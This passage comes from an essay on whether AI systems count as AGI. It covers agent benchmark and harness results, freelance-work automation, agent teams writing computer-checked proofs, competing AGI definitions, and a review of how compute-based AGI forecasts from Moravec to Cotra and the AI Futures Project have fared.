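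Different teams ran these tests, and Sol came out after the public games, so its training data may have included them. Even so, most of the improvement came from letting the model write things down, run code and consult its own records. Requiring a tested program added less than three points to the score of Rodionov's simplest version.

The provider adapter is the best evidence that assembling components can supply what a model lacks. It contains no strategy for the games, it worked on hidden games, and it helped Google's model as well as OpenAI's. The adapter helps by letting the model remember the plan behind its last move, as a human player does. Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort support this explanation. With the standard harness, raising the effort from medium to maximum lifted its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning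 effort set to none. Under the standard harness, Astra probably spent much of the extra thinking working out things it had already worked out.

The two changes required no new chips and no new theory of learning. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or 28% less than its 62.7% run. Part of the reason for July's 7.8% score was that the test software deleted the models' reasoning, though a critic at the time could reasonably have cited the score as proof that language models lacked some essential idea. Assembly alone doesn't explain Astra's result, because the same two changes got Sol only to 38.3%, on easier games. Astra's training must have contributed a great deal too.

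The total of $18,817 for 55 games comes to about $342 a game, for puzzles that people can solve in about 20 minutes. That price may reflect how companies run and charge for frontier models more than what the task needs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that ran on one graphics card for nine hours. It used an open model of 176 billion parameters, which Frieder shrank by removing parts of the network and storing much of the rest in three-bit numbers. The entry scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design, inference and training. Voss made a similar point about building intelligence in 2002, although Voss rejected language models as the core.

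None of this tests whether a system improves over time. Rodionov's agents started each game with an empty workspace, so they couldn't learn from earlier games. Continual learning was the clearest weakness in the tests of separate abilities, but it hardly matters in a game that lasts 20 minutes.

### Longer jobs

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled people to do the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, from emptysqua.re, reports that the record rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

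In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR revised its set of tasks and found the same long-run doubling time of about seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the revision, argues that recent growth is closer to tenfold a year. It attributes this to developers moving compute into reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will slow once that becomes a sizeable share of their spending. Extrapolating from o3's two hours gives about 14 hours by December 2026 at the slower rate and about 90 at the faster one. Measurements at such lengths are becoming unreliable. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

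A long time horizon doesn't make an agent dependable. A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours has a one in eight chance of finishing three ten-hour tasks in a row, if its failures are independent.

AI agents look much less capable when tested on paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, contains 240 projects that clients had commissioned in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of more than 25 hours per project. Human judges compare the agent's work on each project with a professional's, and the project counts as automated if they rate the agent's work at least as good.

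When the index came out, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects, or 6 of them. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%. The newer models also had better harnesses, so better models don't explain all of this gain either.

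Progress has been fast, but the best agent still fell short on about five out of six projects. Many of the projects end in a drawing, a video or a game that a client has to look at, and weak visual perception probably hurts these more than projects that produce text. High scores wouldn't show that an agent works as one general system, because an employee also has to find out what the task is. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that such benchmark tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

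### Teams of agents

When a job is too big for one agent, developers can divide it among many. The best examples come from mathematics. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, working under one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger job, in which dozens of agents spent 24 days turning the classification of finite simple groups, about 15,000 pages of human argument, into a form that a computer could check. They found errors in the published proof, most of them minor.

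Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, so the agents had an outline to follow. Radar Digital (2026) reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* that a team of agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, had since proved a new result, one case of a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s.

Marcus accepts that models can recover from mistakes in some areas, including mathematics, where a program can check each step. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and tries again whenever the program finds a mistake, 1,000 steps take about 1,111 attempts. No program can check whether a client will like an animation, which helps explain why agents can complete a 15,000-page proof but still fail at most freelance projects.

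Experiments in AI research produce numerical results, but choosing which experiments to run takes judgement. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

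It is hard to know how much to trust that figure, because a model that rates Claude's work may share Claude's blind spots, and people can disagree about who led a project that Claude and an engineer did together. If Anthropic used the same rating method throughout, the increase is probably more reliable than the level. Leading research is also much more demanding than writing code. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which reports on a securities filing, implies that people still set the direction for a lot of code they no longer write.

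### Where the system still comes apart

The same agent can do well on one run and fail badly on the next. On one game, Rodionov's most elaborate version scored between 48% and 100% with three of his four settings. With the fourth, which used the stronger model at the higher effort, it scored 4.8% and left five levels unsolved. In a run that he discarded for technical reasons, the agent spent 1,008 moves on an opening level that takes people about 61. He describes these failures as tunnel vision, in which the agent settles on a wrong idea and explains away the evidence against it. An average over 25 games hides such failures, but someone relying on the agent for one important task would notice them.

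The best models also still make small mistakes, and they answered only about 86% of the question families in *Humanity's First Exam* consistently. A mistake about the colour of a letter is harmless in a quiz, but a similar mistake can spoil a long project if nobody catches it.

Unfamiliar projects that last for weeks combine these problems with the lack of continual learning. An agent has to notice when its approach is wrong, find the relevant notes among thousands, and get better at the job while doing it. The freelance projects are long, but each comes with a clear description and ends with one delivery. They don't show whether an agent could take over a client from a colleague and keep the client happy for a year.

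Physical work is further behind, and ARC-AGI-3 gives little reason to expect that to change soon. The game changes only when the player acts, every object sits in grid cells, and an undo key may reverse a mistake. A robot carrying soup has none of these advantages. In principle, it could use the same cycle of guessing, predicting and checking, but it would first need to perceive the scene accurately, and it couldn't undo a spill.

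### Do existing systems already count?

Brockman had unusually good evidence when he welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September. One model had learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people and could also write software and operate a computer. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 65.7% for Sol, and took roughly 40 minutes per task instead of 75. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls the model "a meaningful step change". A supporter of Brockman's view could add that a person with amnesia who relies on a notebook still has general intelligence, so relying on a harness shouldn't disqualify a model from being called AGI.

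But the foundation did not say that Astra was an AGI. It is developing ARC-AGI-4, for release in early 2027, to test whether systems can come up with new ideas. EconoTimes also objects that efficiency in puzzle games doesn't show that a system performs well across human cognitive abilities, and that OpenAI published no Astra score for GDPval, a test of work tasks from 44 occupations. That omission matters because OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work.

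The same evidence gives different answers under different standards.

| Standard for AGI | Where systems stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Median human performance on most cognitive tasks (Google DeepMind) | Plausibly met, depending on which tasks count |
| A well-educated adult's level in all ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not met by a model alone, which stores no lasting memories |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy (OpenAI's Charter) | Not shown; Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8% of the freelance projects |
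| Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Shown for short puzzle games, not for skills in general |

Someone who uses the first standard and someone who uses the third can accept every score in this section and still disagree about whether AGI exists. It also matters whether they judge the whole system or the model alone, because Astra reached human efficiency on the hidden games with the provider adapter but not with the standard harness.

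People also disagree about the facts, including whether the next model will fix the erratic runs, whether notes can replace learning on the job, and whether success in games carries over to work that nobody has described in advance. To find out whether two people disagree about what today's best agent can do or only about what to call it, one could ask them how it would do in an ordinary office job over six months, with the same help as a new employee. If both expect it to fail, they disagree only about the name.

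## What the forecasts said and how they fared

People have been predicting the date of AGI for half a century, and enough of those dates have passed to compare some predictions with what happened. Forecasts based on computing power are the easiest to check because their assumptions are numerical.

### From a hardware trend to a date

A compute-based forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate how much training compute AGI would need with the methods of some starting year.
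2. Find the largest training run of that year.
3. Project the yearly growth of effective compute, by multiplying the growth in spending, compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency.
4. Work out when effective compute will reach the requirement.

If growth is steady, the last step is one line:

years to wait = log(required compute / current compute) / log(growth per year)

Suppose a forecaster starts in 2020, when GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train, and assumes a requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. This was Cotra's median for her medium-horizon anchor, which contained the halfway point of her probabilities. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra and Davidson expected growth of 3.6-fold a year and that the actual rate was 10.7-fold.

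| Yearly growth in effective compute | Date if AGI needs 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | Date if it needs ten times as much | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (better chips only) | 2085 | 2091 | 5.7 years |
| 3.6× (expected) | 2041 | 2042 | 1.8 years |
| 10.7× (actual) | 2031 | 2032 | 1 year |

A tenfold error in the requirement matters much less than an error in the growth rate. Even if the requirement is wrong by a factor of a million, the date moves by only 11 years at the expected growth rate and 6 at the actual rate. Cotra's own median was later than the 2041 in the table, partly because she didn't expect spending to keep growing so fast.

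### Moravec's moving date

Most early forecasts gave a date for a machine as powerful as a brain, on the assumption that intelligence would follow. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled how his own dates had changed. The 2009 revision comes from Grace (2015), who was investigating hardware prices for AI Impacts.

| Forecast made in | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
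|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | about 2000 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020–2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| 2009 | 10¹⁴ | A home computer | 2029–2039 |

The first two dates depended on a project the size of the Apollo programme or the nuclear weapons laboratories, and nobody started one. Moravec later raised his estimate of the brain's computing power and lowered the price he had in mind for a computer to match it, and both changes pushed the date back. In 2009 he added a decade or so because he thought computers were getting cheaper more slowly than before. Grace knew of no evidence for such a slowdown.

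John McCarthy, the AI pioneer who was Moravec's adviser at Stanford, believed that existing computers were already fast enough. He joked that the field was waiting for two Newtons and three Einsteins. Nobody can chart the supply of such scientists, which may be why most forecasts that give a date have come from people who blame weak hardware.

Moravec forecast hardware well. In 1988 he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations a second by about 2010. By 2004 several had passed that level, including a cluster of 1,100 Macintoshes at Virginia Tech that cost about $6 million.

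### Bostrom's case for 2033

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) made separate forecasts for hardware and software. Bostrom thought matching the brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024, though AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for access. At the rates chips were then improving, needing ten times as much computing power would add three to five years.

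IBM's Blue Gene/L reached the lower figure on schedule, with 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005. The Colossus 2 data centre now has about 15,000 times as much computing power as the higher figure.

Bostrom made "a wild guess" that the software would take fifteen years. He thought that by about 2012 neuroscientists might know enough about the brain's learning rules for engineers to copy them. Deep learning did take off in 2012, so his timing was roughly right, but its networks learn by backpropagation, a procedure that works out how much each weight contributed to an error, rather than by rules copied from the brain. Bostrom had considered backpropagation and written that it worked for a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well".

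Bostrom set out a case that superintelligence, a much higher bar than AGI, would arrive by 2033. In 2008 he added that he gave this a probability of less than 50%.

### When brain-sized computers got cheap

Grace's prices allow a simple test of the idea that hardware is nearly all that matters. In 2015, computing cost about 10⁻¹³ dollars an hour per FLOP/s. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power converts to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so on that estimate, matching the brain cost about $3 an hour. By the same arithmetic, that much computing had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. Grace pointed out that if Moravec's figure was right and software was easy, the robot revolution should already have begun.

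It hadn't, so one of those assumptions was wrong. Someone who still thought computing power was the main obstacle could say that the brain does more computation than Moravec thought. Using Sandberg and Bostrom's higher estimates, Grace got dates from 2027 to 2055.

A better defence is that these forecasts counted the computation needed to run a mind but left out the computation needed to train one. Using Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second for the brain, Cotra's estimate for one human lifetime falls to about 10²³ operations. That is roughly the computation used to train GPT-3, the model that persuaded many researchers to focus on scaling. On this reading, the important date was around 2020 rather than 2009. The match is probably partly luck, given how uncertain the brain estimates are.

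### One wrong growth rate

Cotra avoided that omission by forecasting training compute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, her 2020 report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Two years later she moved her median to 2040, partly because she now thought AI that could do most AI research would be enough, since it would quickly lead to the rest.

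Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, built on Cotra's work and added this feedback. He guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, that increase would take about seven years. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published the report, gives his median as three years in its summary. The time is shorter because investment rises and AI takes over more and more of the research. The change brought the median date for AGI forward from 2053 to 2043.

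In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with five years of data. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson had been nearly right about spending and the price of compute. They had ignored the growing length of training runs, which made their forecasts slightly less accurate. Their big mistake was about algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to improve by 30% a year. It actually improved by 200% a year. With the new numbers, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030.

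Cotra relied mainly on the AlexNet study but lowered its rate because she thought progress towards a transformative model would be harder than progress on one narrow test. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. The unadjusted AlexNet rate of 1.7-fold would change the 2041 in the first table to 2037.

The corrected forecast is still unconfirmed, and it uses the threefold rate for algorithms, though published estimates run from 1.6-fold to 60-fold. Cotra's original date has not been ruled out. She defines transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, which could conceivably take until the 2050s even if AGI comes much sooner.

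### Can a brain date an invention?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research institute MIRI, rejects the whole approach. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he imagines an argument with Moravec in 1988. He says the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. A forecaster can graph the first but can hardly measure the second, and knows almost nothing about the third.

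He compares this to a joke law under which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the IQ needed today.

Yudkowsky thinks studying the brain doesn't reveal how much computing power general machine intelligence needs, because an engineered mind need not work like a brain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so brains have to do in parallel much of what a chip could do in sequence. He is confident that a skilled enough designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations than a brain, but nobody can say how many fewer without having the design.

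Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied on his blog, Cold Takes, that Cotra's model is mainly useful for setting a rough latest date for transformative AI, not for pinpointing a year. If a wasteful method would work with enough compute, AGI should arrive by the time somebody can afford that method. He explains that a breakthrough in algorithms could bring transformative AI much sooner than the model implies.

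Karnofsky's latest date assumes that we already know a method that would work with enough compute, however wasteful. If present methods can never reach AGI, no amount of compute will be enough, and the model can't be used to estimate a date. Yudkowsky doubted that the wasteful method would work. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Models have since gone well past that point, and no completely new kind of AI has replaced them. This counts against him, though developers also added reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so nobody ran exactly the experiment he described.

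Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast was too late. He expected AGI before the 2050s because either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or somebody would find a better method in the meantime.

He also cited the writer Charles Platt's half-serious rule that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. Bostrom argued for a date 35 years ahead, and Cotra's first median was 32 years ahead. The rule no longer fits, since Cotra's 2022 median was 18 years ahead and some forecasts from late 2026 are for the following year.

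### Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored predictions over a much shorter period, 18 months. They came from AI experts, company leaders, the public, Todd himself and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. In the table, FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

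| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI finishes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
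| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most, and experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd did better than most on several questions, but he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

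He gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misread low scores. If a score has just gone from 2% to 4%, a forecaster who adds two points at a time expects 10% after three more steps. Early progress on a benchmark is closer to doubling at each step, which would give 32%.

Several of the six missed forecasts in the table have the same cause. Anyone who expected the slower trend would have missed on mathematics, programming and long tasks together. The table is therefore good evidence that people misjudged one trend, but weaker evidence that they will always underestimate progress. Todd may have overestimated revenue when he predicted $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

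*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, was among the most aggressive forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to 75%. Todd estimates 70–90%. The scenario was too fast, but it was more accurate than most of the forecasts that people had considered sensible.

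### Dates from late 2026

The AI Futures Project still uses effective compute, but it no longer bases the requirement on the brain. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's model originally required an estimate of how long a task an AI must be able to finish before an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. They admit that this length is unclear and might not be finite.

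In practice, forecasters still set the requirement by judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year because a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. He thought task length was doubling every four months, so this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

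In November the group moved its dates again, mainly because of a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Under the group's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large was below 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

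This is a lot to conclude from one company's internal data. At the low end of METR's range, AI would be speeding up progress only about 1.2-fold, and there would be much less reason to change the date.

Two founders of DeepMind also expect AGI soon. Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By "Minimal AGI" he means a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has suggested asking whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity.

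The latest large survey of AI researchers in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is from 2023. The survey's median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median for full automation of labour was 2116.

| Forecaster | Date | What has to exist |
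|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% chance before 2028 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |
| Legg | 65% chance before 2028 | AI that can do what people typically can |
| Hassabis | late 2028 to late 2029 | The full range of human cognitive abilities |
| Sutton | 5, 10 or even 20 years away | An agent that keeps learning from its own experience |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 (median) | Machines that outperform people at every task |
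| Dettmers | never | AI that can also do physical work |

Legg and Hassabis may not disagree, since Hassabis gives a later date for a higher standard. Lifland and colleagues make a much bolder forecast than Legg, because they expect something far more capable by about the same date. They reach that date by assuming that AI will speed up its own development. The researchers' estimate of 2047 is hard to rely on, because a similar survey a year later was off by 28 years on the date of a major mathematical result. Rewording the same question can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

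### From benchmark scores to AGI

Somebody who forecast FrontierMath scores correctly has shown that they can extrapolate a trend. To forecast a date for AGI, they also need to know what score would amount to AGI, and no benchmark includes that threshold. Sarma and colleagues point out that no AGI forecasts have resolved yet, so there are none to calibrate anybody's judgement against.

Benchmarks also stop being informative just when forecast dates start to depend on them. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the record 50% time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete half the time, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded that her forecast was much too low, but noted that the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran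 from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test was nearly saturated. At a doubling time of four months, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take more than a year.

AI's effect on the economy has been easier to predict than its benchmark scores. Todd and most other forecasters expected little visible effect on GDP or employment by now, and he judges that they were right. People could be badly wrong about how well AI would do mathematics and still be right about its effect on the economy, so the two aren't linked closely enough to predict the timing of one from the other.

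Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, examines *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast Kokotajlo published in 2021. The forecast correctly described chatbots, written reasoning and agents, and came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of its predictions about politics and culture failed. Forecasters like Kokotajlo may therefore be better at predicting when a machine could do most jobs than when it will be doing them. This difference matters most for definitions of AGI that involve the economy.
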